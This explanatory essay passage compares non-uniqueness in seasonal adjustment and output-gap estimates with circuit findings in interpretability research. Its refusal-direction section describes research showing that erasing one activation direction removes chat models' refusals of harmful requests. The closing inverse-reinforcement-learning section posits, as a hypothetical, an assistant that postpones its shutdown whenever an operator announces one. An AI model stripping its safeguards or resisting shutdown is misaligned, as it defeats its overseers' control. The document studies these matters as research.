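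Lookup tables are an extreme case, but Hadad and colleagues found a similar failure in ordinary circuits. They searched for circuits in a network that classifies handwritten digits, once by checking sample images and once by proving that the circuit stays close to the network for all slightly altered versions of those images. Both kinds of circuit passed the check on the sample images, but only 19 per cent of the first kind stayed close on all the altered images, compared with 100 per cent of the second. The proven circuits were only slightly larger, with about 16 neurons instead of 13, but each took about ten minutes to find instead of a third of a second.

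Such proofs cover only small changes to known inputs. Suppose a language model has refused every harmful request in a test. One split attributes the refusals to a part that recognises harmful intent, and another to a part that recognises certain alarming words. If every request in the test contained one of those words, both splits predict the results perfectly. Given a harmful request in innocent language, the model should refuse according to the first split and help according to the second.

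A pragmatist can try such a request only after thinking of it. The realist is therefore right that good predictions on known inputs are not enough for safety, but that doesn't show that the developer needs a unique split. If 50 different circuits all depend on the word detector, and the refusals stop when the developer disables it, the differences in their wiring hardly matter. If some circuits use the word detector and others detect intent, the developer knows the evidence is insufficient and which kind of request to test next.

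## Why are published trends and seasonal patterns revised?

An office that has settled on one split still has to revise its published figures. It may publish one value for the March trend in April and a different one in June, even if its rule and the March count haven't changed, because the best estimate for March depends partly on the counts for later months.

### Estimating without the future

If employment jumps in March, the following months show whether the jump lasted. The best estimate of the March trend therefore uses the months on both sides, and is called a two-sided estimate. When March is the newest month, the office has to use a one-sided estimate, which uses only March and earlier months. Findley and McElroy explain that this amounts to using the two-sided formula with forecasts in place of the missing months. Real counts replace the forecasts as they come in, and the estimate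 changes to the extent that the forecasts were wrong.

In the trend-plus-noise model with θ = 0.5, we can calculate the weights for the random-walk trend and for the smoothest trend, which the canonical rule selects:

| | Current month | One month away | Two months away | Three months away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-walk trend, two-sided | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.042 |
| Random-walk trend, one-sided | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
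| Smoothest trend, two-sided | 0.25 | 0.188 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Smoothest trend, one-sided | 0.438 | 0.281 | 0.141 | 0.070 |

The weights keep halving after that. With two-sided weights, the random-walk trend puts a third of the weight on the current month, a third on earlier months and a third on later months.

Suppose the series has stood at 100 for years and jumps to 106. In the model, half of any surprise lasts on average, so the forecast for every later month is 103. The first estimate of the random-walk trend is the average of 100 for the past, 106 for the current month and 103 for the future, which is 103. If the series stays at 106, the future value becomes 106 and the final estimate is 104. If the series drops straight back to 100, the final estimate is 102.

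The smoothest trend gives 0.25 of the weight to the current month and 0.375 to each side. Its first estimate is 102.625, and it ends at 103.75 or 101.5. Most of the change comes quickly:

| | First estimate | One month later | Two months later | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-walk trend, jump lasts | 103 | 103.75 | 103.94 | 104 |
| Random-walk trend, jump reverses | 103 | 102.25 | 102.06 | 102 |
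| Smoothest trend, jump lasts | 102.63 | 103.47 | 103.68 | 103.75 |
| Smoothest trend, jump reverses | 102.63 | 101.78 | 101.57 | 101.5 |

### Smoother trends change more

The final revision is larger for the smoothest trend (1.125) than for the random-walk trend (1), but the smoothest trend moves more gently. If the jump lasts, the final smoothest trend rises by only 1.5 in the month of the jump, compared with 2 for the final random-walk trend. It is smoother because its formula gives less weight to the current month and more to the neighbouring months, half of which are in the future.

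Findley and McElroy cite Agustín Maravall's general 1986 result that a trend or seasonal part with all its white noise removed has a larger revision variance than any other admissible version of it. Maravall and Planas extend this to any division of a series into two parts. As noise moves from one part to the other, the revision variance follows a curve that bends upwards, so it is always highest at one of the two canonical splits.

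A revision is only part of the error in a first estimate, since some error remains even with unlimited later data. The two are independent, so their variances add up. In our example, a noise variance of n gives a revision variance of n²/3, on top of the n − (4/3)n² that remains:

| Noise variance | Revision | Error that remains | Total error of the first estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (trend is the series itself) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
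| 0.25 | 0.021 | 0.167 | 0.188 |
| 0.5 (random-walk trend) | 0.083 | 0.167 | 0.250 |
| 0.5625 (smoothest trend) | 0.105 | 0.141 | 0.246 |

Small revisions do not show that a split is right. The smoothest trend has the largest revisions, but its first estimate is slightly more accurate than the random-walk trend's. An office that wanted only to avoid revisions would choose the top row, where the trend is just the series and so never changes.

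Large revisions don't show that a split is wrong either. Maravall and Planas point out that all admissible splits give the same forecasts, because the best forecast of white noise is always zero. In our example, every split gives a forecast of 103. The later counts that make the office revise its trend are equally surprising under every split, so the office can't use them to choose one.

In Maravall and Planas's monthly model, the newest adjusted figure has an error variance of 0.263. Another year of data reduces this to 0.153, and unlimited data would reduce it to 0.125, so revision can remove more than half of the initial error variance. Across a range of similar models, roughly a third to a half of it always remains.

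An office can calculate the likely size of a revision in advance, because it depends on the model and not on the particular figures. If the shocks in our example are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3, there is a 95 per cent chance that the first estimate of the smoothest trend will change by less than 1.9. Findley and McElroy note that such calculations treat the fitted model as correct, so they don't account for the possibility that new data will lead the office to change the model.

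### What the newest figure cannot show

The jump to 106 could be a one-off outlier or a lasting shift, just as the sudden fall in employment could be due to a strike or factory closures. The first estimate, 103, is a compromise between these two possibilities. In seasonal data, the seasonal pattern may also have changed.

We can see this in a simple model from Findley and McElroy for a series observed twice a year, where each figure equals the one a year earlier plus a random shock. The final seasonal effect is 6/16 of the current figure, minus 4/16 of the figure on each side, plus 1/16 of the figures a year before and a year after. Suppose employment has long been 90 in the first half of the year and 110 in the second, so the seasonal effect in the second half is 10. Then one second half comes in at 94:

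| What happened | Next two figures | Seasonal effect | Adjusted figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet known (forecasts) | 90, 94 | 3 | 91 |
| A one-off fall | 90, 110 | 4 | 90 |
| A lasting fall in the level | 74, 94 | 7 | 87 |
| A lasting change in second halves | 90, 94 | 3 | 91 |

This model lets the seasonal pattern change very easily, so it attributes 7 of the 16 points of the fall to the pattern before anyone knows whether that is right. An office can override this by declaring the fall an outlier or a level shift, which keeps the seasonal effect at 10 and makes the adjusted figure 84 instead of 91. If second halves turn out to have changed for good, the office has to reverse that decision later.

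Statisticians have to wait for the next year's figures to check a seasonal pattern, but an interpretability researcher who isn't sure whether a circuit's behaviour on one prompt is a fluke can write more prompts and test them the same day.

### The pandemic and seasonal factors

The collapse of spring 2020 forced statistical offices to make this kind of decision for many series at once. Saad and Walker (2026), in *Probabilistic Seasonality*, examined how X-13, the current successor to X-11, would have adjusted eight monthly US series. They added one month at a time and always used the latest version of the unadjusted data, so every change in their results comes from re-estimating the split, not from late survey returns.

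They followed the seasonal effect assigned to the month of the shock, which was April 2020 for seven of the series and May for business inventories. The revision to this effect peaked 37 months after the shock for payroll employment and housing starts, and 33 months after it for retail sales. For every series except durable-goods orders, the peak came at least ten months after the shock. Most peaks were larger than 95 per cent of the revisions made over the same interval before the pandemic.

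The delay is partly due to outliers. For payroll employment, industrial production and retail sales, X-13 at first treated much of the shock as outliers, with effects of about 15 to 20 per cent, and left the seasonal effect within about 0.1 per cent of the previous year's. This was reasonable, since the pandemic shock was not expected to recur every April. But X-13 repeats its search for outliers whenever new data arrive, and averages each month with the same month in neighbouring years. In the common 3×5 average, the seasonal effect for one April draws on the three Aprils that follow. The peak for payroll employment came in May 2023, just after the third of those Aprils.

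### Output gaps in real time

Revisions to trends can be larger still. Central banks use the output gap, the difference between an economy's actual output and its trend, to judge whether the economy needs stimulus or restraint. Orphanides and van Norden (2002), in *The Unreliability of Output-Gap Estimates in Real Time*, found that revisions to estimates of the US gap are about as large as the gap itself.

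In their earlier working paper, Orphanides and van Norden (2001) separated the causes of these revisions. They applied eight methods of estimating the trend to the output figures available in each quarter from 1965 to 1997. They then repeated this with the figures published in 2000, but still stopped the data at each quarter in turn. Any difference between these two sets of estimates must come from corrections to the output data. Any difference between the second set and the final estimates, which use the whole series, comes from having later data. For some methods, they also separated the effect of better parameter estimates from the effect of knowing where output went next.

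Most of the revision came from the difficulty of estimating a trend at the end of a series, though corrections to the data also mattered. The correlation between the first and final estimates of the gap ranged from 0.49 to 0.89, and was lowest for the Hodrick–Prescott filter, a popular smoothing formula. Methods that also used inflation to estimate the gap were no more reliable.

The errors also persist from one quarter to the next. The correlation between successive quarters' revisions was between 0.80 and 0.96, so if this quarter's estimate is too low, next quarter's probably will be too. A central bank therefore can't solve the problem by waiting a few months and averaging the estimates.

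Estimates that draw on professional judgement have also been revised heavily. For the 1980s and early 1990s, the typical revision to the Federal Reserve staff's estimate of the gap was 2.84 per cent of output, while the gap's standard deviation was 2.44 per cent. A 2016 study by Edge and Rudd found that the Federal Reserve's estimates had become more reliable since the mid-1990s. But according to *The Federal Reserve's output gap*, much of this improvement disappears if the final estimates include the revisions made after the global financial crisis. The early estimates no longer tend to be too low, as they did in the 1980s, but the revisions are still as large as the gap. Even a "final" estimate may therefore be revised again if another crisis changes economists' view of the past.

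### The payroll revisions of August 2025

On 1 August 2025, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) cut its estimates of job growth by 125,000 for May and 133,000 for June. That left gains of fewer than 20,000 jobs in each month, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Update on Payroll Employment Gains Data Revisions*. President Trump called the revisions a "major mistake", according to Bloomberg Government's *Biggest Job Revisions Since 2020 Expose Pitfall of Economic Data* (2025). Erica Groshen, a former head of the BLS, told CBS News that revisions are "a feature, not a bug".

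The combined revision of 258,000 was only 0.16 per cent of total employment, by the figures in the FRED Blog (2025). But the public watches the monthly change, which is a small difference between two large numbers. Edgeworth Economics' *The 258k Employment Revision in the BLS Jobs Report* cites a standard error of about 83,000 for that change. The gain of 73,000 first reported for July therefore had a 95 per cent interval from a loss of 89,500 to a gain of 235,500.

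The BLS revises its jobs figures as more data arrive and recalculates the seasonal factors as the data change. It surveys about 121,000 businesses and public agencies and publishes a first estimate within about three weeks. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), it revises this estimate in each of the next two months as more replies arrive, and again later using administrative records. The revision to the unadjusted count reflects only new and corrected replies, so comparing it with the revision to the adjusted figure shows how much of the latter is seasonal. If the revision lowers the unadjusted change by 90,000 and the adjusted change by 130,000, the other 40,000 comes from the new seasonal factors. This split is approximate because the late replies also affect those factors.

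In August 2025, June's payroll figure was having its first revision. In *BLS revisions to payroll data are concerning*, Horrigan attributes about 40 per cent of that revision, or some 53,000 jobs, to late reports from state and local education. The share of replies arriving in time for the first estimate had fallen from around 70 per cent before the pandemic to 60 per cent.

This was the second revision to the May figure. More than 90 per cent of replies have normally arrived by then, and Horrigan says that most of the change at this stage comes from re-estimating the seasonal factors. Re-estimation therefore probably accounted for a larger share of the revision for May than for June.

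The Congressional Research Service's *Current Employment Survey Monthly Revisions* divides the same revisions by industry and finds that nearly half of the total was in government employment, largely in education. This is compatible with seasonal adjustment accounting for a large share of the May revision. School employment has a strong seasonal pattern, so both new seasonal factors and late replies could have changed the education figures.

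By Horrigan's count, the June revision was the sixth largest in either direction since 2003 and the largest outside the pandemic months.

### Deciding when to revise

An office can't avoid revisions, but it can decide when to publish them. One policy is to estimate the seasonal factors once a year and use forecasts of them until the next review. The adjusted figures then change little during the year, but the annual correction may be large. At the other extreme, the office can choose the model again and re-estimate everything each month. This uses all the new data, but a single odd figure may change the published history. A compromise is to keep the model fixed for a year and re-estimate only its parameters each month.

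The office also has to decide how far back to revise. The BLS revises only the two previous months in its regular monthly releases. Two months would cover 94 per cent of the revision to the random-walk trend in our example, but X-13 was still substantially changing the seasonal effects of April 2020 three years later.

The Bundesbank compared revisions when choosing a new seasonal adjustment method for the daily and weekly series in its index of economic activity. Webel, in *Revisions in Concurrent Seasonal Adjustments*, fixed the settings of each method at the start of 2022 and re-estimated the adjustments every week for two years. An extended version of the model-based approach had the smallest and steadiest revisions on average. Webel notes that methods with smaller early revisions usually take longer to settle. Small early revisions and quick settling are both useful to people who rely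 on the newest figures, but neither shows how close the final figures are to a correct split.

### A distribution over splits

An office could also publish its uncertainty with the figure. *Should we be surprised by the unreliability of real-time output gap estimates?* argues that an inaccurate single estimate may still be informative if the outcome falls within the range the forecaster gave. An output gap estimate of −1 per cent that is later revised to +1 looks like a failure if the office published only the first number, but not if it also published a range from −3 to +2.

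Saad and Walker's method, Seasonal AutoGP, produces such a range for the seasonal part. It builds many candidate models by adding and multiplying four kinds of component: constant, straight-line, smoothly varying and periodic. It weights each candidate by its probability given the data and some initial assumptions. In each candidate, it assigns every term with a periodic component to the seasonal part. The result is a probability distribution over seasonal patterns, including the possibility that there is no seasonal pattern.

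Seasonal AutoGP does not assume that a series is seasonal, which is a disadvantage when data are scarce. In simulations with a known seasonal pattern, three years of monthly data were so noisy that it gave almost no weight to seasonality. With six years of data, it detected seasonality in about 81 per cent of the simulated series, but X-13, which assumes a seasonal pattern, forecast the pattern better at ten of twelve horizons. With twelve years, Seasonal AutoGP was better at ten of the twelve.

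The method estimates how much a figure is likely to change by simulating 1,000 possible versions of the next six months and recalculating the seasonal effect for each. Saad and Walker call the spread of these revisions the Revision Risk. In the month of the pandemic shock, the Revision Risk was above the 95th percentile of its earlier values for four of the eight series. Three months later, it was above that level for all eight.

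The warning was useful but initially too weak. A 90 per cent interval should contain the actual revision about nine times in ten. In the month of the shock, the intervals did so for only two of the eight series. Three months later, they did so for seven, and over the whole test they contained 40 of 56 revisions (71 per cent). Seasonal AutoGP and X-13 eventually produced very similar seasonal patterns (median correlation 0.972), but Seasonal AutoGP made its largest changes within five months of the shock.

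Saad and Walker acknowledge that a distribution over splits does not solve the problem of non-uniqueness. Suppose a series has a yearly pattern whose size grows linearly. If the pattern's average over the year isn't zero, that average also grows linearly, and we can count it as part of either the seasonal component or the trend. Both versions give every possible data set the same probability, so no amount of data can distinguish them. Seasonal AutoGP always includes the growing average in the seasonal component, because its building blocks can't express the other version. It then subtracts the seasonal component's average over the whole period, which fixes the overall level by convention but leaves the growth in the seasonal component.

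The published range therefore covers uncertainty about the model and future data, but only under one definition of the seasonal part. An office that used a different definition could get an equally narrow range around a different figure from the same data.

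## How far do circuit findings change with the data and the analyst?

Findings about circuits in the same network can also change when researchers use different prompts or settings. Later researchers may replace the whole explanation.

### New prompts, same method

Many circuit searches score every connection by how much patching it changes the model's answer, average the scores over a set of prompts, and keep the connections with the highest averages. Patching tens of thousands of connections one at a time is slow, so researchers often use edge attribution patching, which estimates each effect by multiplying the difference in activity between two inputs by the output's sensitivity to that activity.

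Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat such a circuit as an estimate from a sample. The researcher wants to know a connection's average effect over all prompts of some kind, but sees only a few of them. They applied edge attribution patching and its variants to GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. The tasks were the naming task (Anna, Tom and the bag), subject–verb agreement, and predicting a year later than a given one. To find out how much the choice of prompts matters, they drew 100 new data sets from the original prompts with replacement, so some prompts appeared several times and others not at all, and repeated the search on each.

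On average, two circuits found after reshuffling the same prompts shared 56 per cent of the connections that appeared in either. The overlap was 79 per cent between circuits from freshly generated data sets and 80 per cent when Méloux and colleagues paraphrased the prompts. Oddly, reshuffling changed the circuits more than paraphrasing did, but the averages may not be comparable because the researchers did not paraphrase the agreement prompts.

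Some of the variation comes from the model itself. Even with exact patching in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half the mean effect. With the faster estimates, it often exceeded the mean.

Suppose two connections have true average effects of 1.0 and 1.1, and only the stronger belongs in the circuit. If each effect has a standard deviation of 0.5 across prompts and the two vary independently, a sample of 100 prompts will rank them wrongly about 8 per cent of the time. With a standard deviation of 1.5, this rises to 32 per cent, but even then a sample of 10,000 prompts will almost never rank them wrongly. This instability shrinks as data accumulate, and researchers can estimate its likely size in advance.

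More prompts won't help if the two connections have the same effect, or if the fast method is wrong in the same direction every time. Méloux and colleagues therefore distinguish the instability they measured from non-identifiability, which would remain even with unlimited data. In GPT-2 small, the overlaps sometimes clustered around several values, which could happen if the search switched between a few distinct circuits or if a handful of connections were borderline.

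They recommend reporting the average overlap across at least 100 resampled data sets, and tentatively suggest 80 per cent as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. They also propose estimating a distribution over circuits, much as Seasonal AutoGP estimates a distribution over seasonal patterns.

Many of the circuits in these experiments were poor explanations of the model's behaviour. The resampled circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 44 per cent of prompts. In one comparison of settings on the naming task, the circuits had only 3 to 12 connections and their answers differed from the model's at least 69 per cent of the time. Two of these circuits shared only one connection, but neither reproduced the behaviour, so we can infer little from this about whether good explanations agree.

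### The ablation helps define the task

Settings also affect how good a circuit appears. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, re-examined a circuit for the naming task that Wang and colleagues had published in 2023. When the original test ablated everything outside the circuit, the right name kept 87 per cent of its lead.

A researcher running this test must choose whether to ablate whole components or single connections, whether to replace their activity with an average or with activity from another input, and whether to do this at every word or only some. Different reasonable choices gave scores below 0 and above 100 per cent. Miller and colleagues compared seven published studies and found that no two used the same combination.

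Even the order of averaging can change how much of the model's behaviour a circuit appears to keep. Suppose the right name leads by 4 points on one sentence and by 1 on another in the full model, and by 2 on both in the circuit. The total lead falls from 5 to 4, so the circuit keeps 80 per cent of it. But if we calculate a percentage for each sentence first, we get 50 and 200 per cent, which average 125 per cent.

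Miller and colleagues tested whether the choice of ablation affects which circuit is right, using a tiny model compiled from a known program. At each point in a text, the model outputs the share of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the characters' positions, which do not depend on what the characters are. Replacing this connection's activity with activity from another text changes nothing, which implies that the connection is not in the circuit, but setting the activity to zero destroys the position information, which implies that it is part of the circuit.

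An earlier team searched for circuits using the first kind of ablation but defined the correct circuit using the second kind, and three search methods appeared to fail. Miller and colleagues used the first kind for both and adapted all three methods to work on single connections. Each method then recovered the circuit perfectly.

They conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts depends on which ablation the researcher chooses. In the naming task, setting activity to zero tests for everything the model needs, including whatever makes it produce a name at all. Replacing activity with its average preserves whatever makes the model produce a name and isolates the choice between names. The two tests measure different things, so adding prompts will not make their results agree. A statistical office makes a similar choice when it decides whether to include the noise in the adjusted series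 or in the seasonal part.

### Thousands of defensible analyses

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, investigated how much such choices matter in combination. The study uses GPT-2 small, the naming task and software that Miller and colleagues had released. It crosses seven choices:

- the objective that guides the search
- the kind of ablation
- the source of the replacement activity
- the metric for judging a circuit
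- the threshold a circuit has to meet
- the wording of the prompts
- the random seed, which here selects the sample of prompts

Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale fixed the analysis plan before the main run. One of the seven search objectives crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold, and the other 8,279 did not.

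A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement, of the kind a company might file with a regulator, of the circuit's size and main location in the model. The most common statement (41 per cent of the total) attributed the behaviour to a widely distributed circuit in the early layers, and the next (28 per cent) to a sparse circuit in the late layers. Two combinations picked at random gave different statements 73.2 per cent of the time. With nine different statements, the highest possible rate was about 89 per cent.

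Mahale then checked how much disagreement remained when analysts made the same choice on one point:

| What the analysts have in common | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |
| Kind of ablation | 70.1% |
| Evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Circuit size, with size also removed from the statement | 27.1% |

Fixing the seed has a tiny effect because the other six choices still vary, and they are enough to produce nearly all the disagreement. The sample of prompts could still be important.

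The last row shows how much depends on circuit size. The circuits had between 10 and 10,000 connections, and this range also affects another of Mahale's results, that the median pair of circuits shared only 4 per cent of the connections found in either circuit. A circuit of 10 connections can overlap by at most 2 per cent with one of 500, even if the larger contains all of the smaller. From the number of circuits Mahale reports at each size, we calculate that about 47 per cent of pairs could not have overlapped by more than 4 per cent. The low median is therefore weak evidence that the searches disagree about which connections matter most.

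The 27.1 per cent figure better measures disagreement about where the behaviour is located, but it averages over very different cases. All circuits with 5,000 or more connections led to the same statement. At each smaller size, 34 to 58 per cent of pairs led to different statements when the statement included the size class.

Mahale also compared the circuits with random selections of connections. Among selections of equal size, 42.3 per cent of pairs gave different statements when the selections were random, compared with 27.5 per cent for real circuits. When all sizes were pooled, the random selections looked slightly more stable than the circuits, with 67.7 per cent of pairs giving different statements, but only because a random selection of 1,000 or more connections touches every component and always gives the same statement. The searches pick up information about the model, but not enough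 for analysts with different settings to agree on a statement.

### Could a company file the result?

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation that includes the system's general logic. Mahale considers circuits an obvious source of evidence about that logic and proposes a criterion for when the evidence is reliable enough to file. The provider lists every combination of settings that a competent analyst could defend, uses published code to turn each resulting circuit into a statement, and calculates how often the most common statement occurs. At a tolerance of 20 per cent, it must occur in at least 80 per cent of cases.

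The actual share was 41 per cent, so the evidence fails. A simpler statement, meant for a person affected by an automated decision, had only two possible versions. The more common one reached 73 per cent, which also fails. (The criterion is Mahale's proposal and not part of the Act.)

With this criterion, a regulator doesn't have to decide which settings are right. But the result depends on which options the provider lists and how many circuits each produces. For example, one of Mahale's four metrics almost never rejected a circuit, so it accounts for 52 per cent of the statements instead of an equal share of 25 per cent.

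The criterion also measures agreement rather than accuracy. A provider could pass by making the statement so vague that every circuit fits it. If a regulator prescribed every setting, as statistical offices do when they adopt a common convention, analysts would agree completely without knowing any more about the model. Passing the test is therefore only weak evidence that a filing is right, although failing it is a good reason to distrust the filing.

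### One mechanism or several?

Mahale's results seem to conflict with Makou and colleagues' finding that circuits with different wiring were interchangeable in a copying task. Mahale recorded which sentences each circuit got right. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60 per cent of sentences, but their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not all interchangeable.

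A kappa near zero is weaker evidence of different mechanisms when the circuits perform poorly. At the low end, Mahale's circuits got only 51 per cent of sentences right, about the same as guessing between two names. If two circuits' answers are effectively random, they will agree only by chance, even if both circuits are fragments of the same mechanism.

For accurate circuits, kappa depends on the few sentences they get wrong. Suppose two circuits each get 95 out of 100 sentences right and have no errors in common. They agree on 90 sentences but would be expected to agree on 90.5 by chance, so kappa is slightly negative. Such circuits might carry out the same computation with different minor parts missing.

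Makou and colleagues kept the search method fixed and changed the words in the prompts, while Mahale changed the ablation and the metric. If Miller and colleagues are right that the ablation helps define the task, some of Mahale's circuits are for different tasks. Both findings could then be correct, because one method may keep finding variants of a single mechanism while different methods pick out different parts of the model's computation.

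Researchers could test this by grouping only the accurate circuits by ablation. Within each group, they could check whether connections found in just one circuit also help on the prompts used to find the others. The difference may also be due to the tasks or the models. Mahale has planned a repetition on Pythia-160M, but the results so far cover one model and one task.

### Three accounts of how networks combine permutations

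Later researchers may also reinterpret how a network works even when nobody disputes its behaviour. One example is small networks that learn to combine permutations. A permutation of five cards is one of the 120 ways to reorder them. The network receives two permutations and has to name the single permutation equivalent to applying both in turn. Mathematicians call the set of all these permutations a group, and the task group multiplication.

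Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network turns each permutation into a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and finds the permutation whose matrix matches the product. They had four kinds of evidence:

- The network's output scores followed the pattern this algorithm predicts, which explained 85 per cent of their variance.
- The input and output weights worked as lookup tables for the matrices.
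- The researchers could extract the product matrix from the hidden neurons.
- Removing what the algorithm treats as noise did no harm, while removing the parts it needs destroyed performance.

Later that year, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same kind of network and reached a different conclusion. In their account, each neuron helps to check a fact about the result, such as whether the first card ends up in fifth place. The first permutation moves that card to some place, and the second moves whichever card is in some place to fifth. The neuron receives 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 depending on the place in the first permutation, and the same number with the opposite sign if the place in the second is the same. The two numbers cancel only when the places match, and then the first card ends up fifth. Twenty-five such facts are enough to identify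 the result, and all the permutations that share one of them form a coset.

Stander and colleagues found that most of the earlier evidence fitted their account too. For example, a network that counts how many cosets a candidate answer shares with the right answer also produces scores that follow the predicted pattern. They could not find the lookup tables or the matrix multiplication, except in a simple case where each matrix is just 1 or −1. In one of their interventions, replacing the neurons' nonlinearity with the absolute value reduced the network's error, as expected under the coset account but not the matrix account.

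Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that the neurons' weights show the matrix pattern and the coset pattern at once, so both teams had observed something real. Together, the two patterns mean that the matrices rearrange a small set of points, such as the corners of a tetrahedron. This explains why networks learn one kind of 4 × 4 matrix much more often than another. The common kind rearranges 5 points and needs 25 neurons, while the rarer kind rearranges at least 10 points and needs 100.

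Wu and colleagues tested how complete their explanation was by turning it into a proof of the network's accuracy. A program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, then calculates how far the real network's scores could differ from the ideal ones. If the right answer leads by more than that difference in the idealised network, the real network must give the right answer too.

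Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. For 45 of them, the proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent, in about a third of the time it takes to test every input. For roughly half, it guaranteed nothing, and a closer look showed that many of these networks depart from the explanation. The coset account alone gave no guarantee for any network, though they accept that a less pessimistic proof might do better. They also repeated the earlier interventions on a network where they knew the coset account could not hold and got results in the same direction as before, so those interventions gave the account little support.

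The explanation changed because researchers thought of new hypotheses and stricter tests. They needed no new data, since the network accepts only 14,400 pairs of permutations and a computer can test them all in about two seconds. Statisticians also revise their figures when they adopt a new model, as economists did when they allowed for a change of slope in GDP, but such revisions do not shrink predictably as data accumulate. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) studies these networks using a theory of what training produces.

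### Is there a single direction for refusal?

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, subtracted chat models' average activity on harmless requests from their average activity on harmful ones. In each of 13 models, erasing a direction found this way greatly reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues call the result "more of an existence proof" and leave open whether the direction represents refusal, harm, danger or something without a simple name.

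Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found many directions that control refusal, although the earlier paper's title suggests that each model has only one. They trained directions to control refusal instead of calculating them from averages. In every model they tested, they found sets of up to five perpendicular directions that could be mixed in any positive proportions and still control refusal.

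Perpendicular directions may still belong to one mechanism. When Wollschläger and colleagues erased one direction, a perpendicular one became weaker in later layers. They therefore searched for directions that barely affect each other's strength in any layer, and found several that still influence refusal. This is good evidence against a single mechanism. However, they trained all the directions on the same target responses, which they generated using the original direction. They acknowledge that shared targets may limit how distinct the mechanisms are.

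The direction also depends on how researchers calculate it. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) contrasts refusals with wrong answers and reports that two standard methods, applied to the same layer, gave directions about 63 degrees apart (a cosine similarity of 0.46). The first method takes the direction from the centre of one group to the centre of the other. The second finds the direction that best separates individual cases, so it gives less weight to dimensions in which each group is widely spread. Suppose the centres differ equally on two uncorrelated dimensions, but both groups are twice as spread out on the first dimension. The first method then gives the direction (1, 1) and the second gives (1, 4). More prompts would make each estimate more precise but would not bring the two closer together.

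*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a wider range of refusals, covering 11 categories. It finds that their directions typically have similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, with some pairs nearly perpendicular. Yet steering along any of these directions has a similar effect. The proposed explanation is that the categories share a core of features, while other features affect the style of the refusal.

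An earlier study found that refusal directions were roughly parallel across languages. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) confirms this for English and Belarusian, but not for Bashkir, Tajik or Yoruba. The Bashkir direction is almost perpendicular to the English one at the layer used for the comparison. However, the Bashkir signal is strongest several layers later, so comparing the languages at a single layer may exaggerate the difference.

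Researchers have also made progress on what the original direction represents. *Minionese* (2026) reports that in 2025 Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal, and showed that a model can still represent a request as harmful when it fails to refuse it.

Adding a language or a category of refusal changes the set of cases that the direction is supposed to describe, so the average direction may shift each time and need not settle as more are added. The experiments by Arditi and colleagues still show that one direction can control refusal on the kinds of request they tested. The later work contradicts only the stronger claim that no other direction can.

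## Can a model's conduct be divided among drives?

Safety researchers often explain a model's conduct by drives such as self-preservation or persistence with a task, which they usually have to infer from that conduct. In inverse reinforcement learning, a simplified version of this problem, an observer knows an agent's every action and tries to work out its goal.

### Inferring a goal from behaviour

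In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer chooses a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or action, and an algorithm searches for the policy (a rule for what to do in every situation) that collects the most reward over time. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the policy and looks for the reward function. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the example of driving. It would be hard to write down exactly how much more pedestrians matter than stop signs, but an algorithm might infer it from recordings of human drivers.

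Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which reward functions fit a given policy. A reward function fits if the agent could not gain by departing from the policy. Suppose a cleaning robot can move between a kitchen and a hall, and it always goes to the kitchen and stays there. Let k be the reward for a step in the kitchen and h the reward for a step in the hall. Each step spent in the hall instead of the kitchen replaces a k with an h, so the robot's policy is optimal whenever k is at least as large as h. Kitchen and hall rewards of 1 and 0 fit, as do 100 and 99, or −1 and −5. Rewards of 0 and 0 also fit, and an all-zero reward fits any other policy too, because the agent could never gain by acting differently.

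Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward function that maximizes the margin by which the observed action beats the next best, minus a penalty for large rewards. If we limit rewards to between −1 and 1, a small penalty gives 1 for the kitchen and −1 for the hall, while a large one gives 0 for both. The robot does the same thing whichever penalty we choose, so this rule, like the canonical rule for trends, gives one answer by convention.

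Observing behaviour in more varied settings can help tell drives apart. If the kitchen contains both the dirt and the charger, we can move the charger to the hall and see where the robot goes. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) consider agents that favour better actions without always choosing the best one. They prove that observing such an agent pursue the same reward in sufficiently different environments can be enough to recover the reward, up to a constant.

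### Goals and competence

That result assumes we know how the agent turns its goal into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They call the agent's way of choosing actions, including all its skill and mistakes, its planner. An observer sees only the policy that results from applying the planner to the reward function, so there are two unknowns and one observation, as with the two numbers that sum to 10.

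Take an assistant that postpones its shutdown whenever an operator announces one. At least three accounts fit:

| Account | Reward for postponing | Reward for complying | How the agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wants to keep running and is good at it | 1 | 0 | Highest reward |
| It wants to shut down and always fails | −1 | 0 | Lowest reward |
| It wants nothing | 0 | 0 | Fixed rule: postpone |

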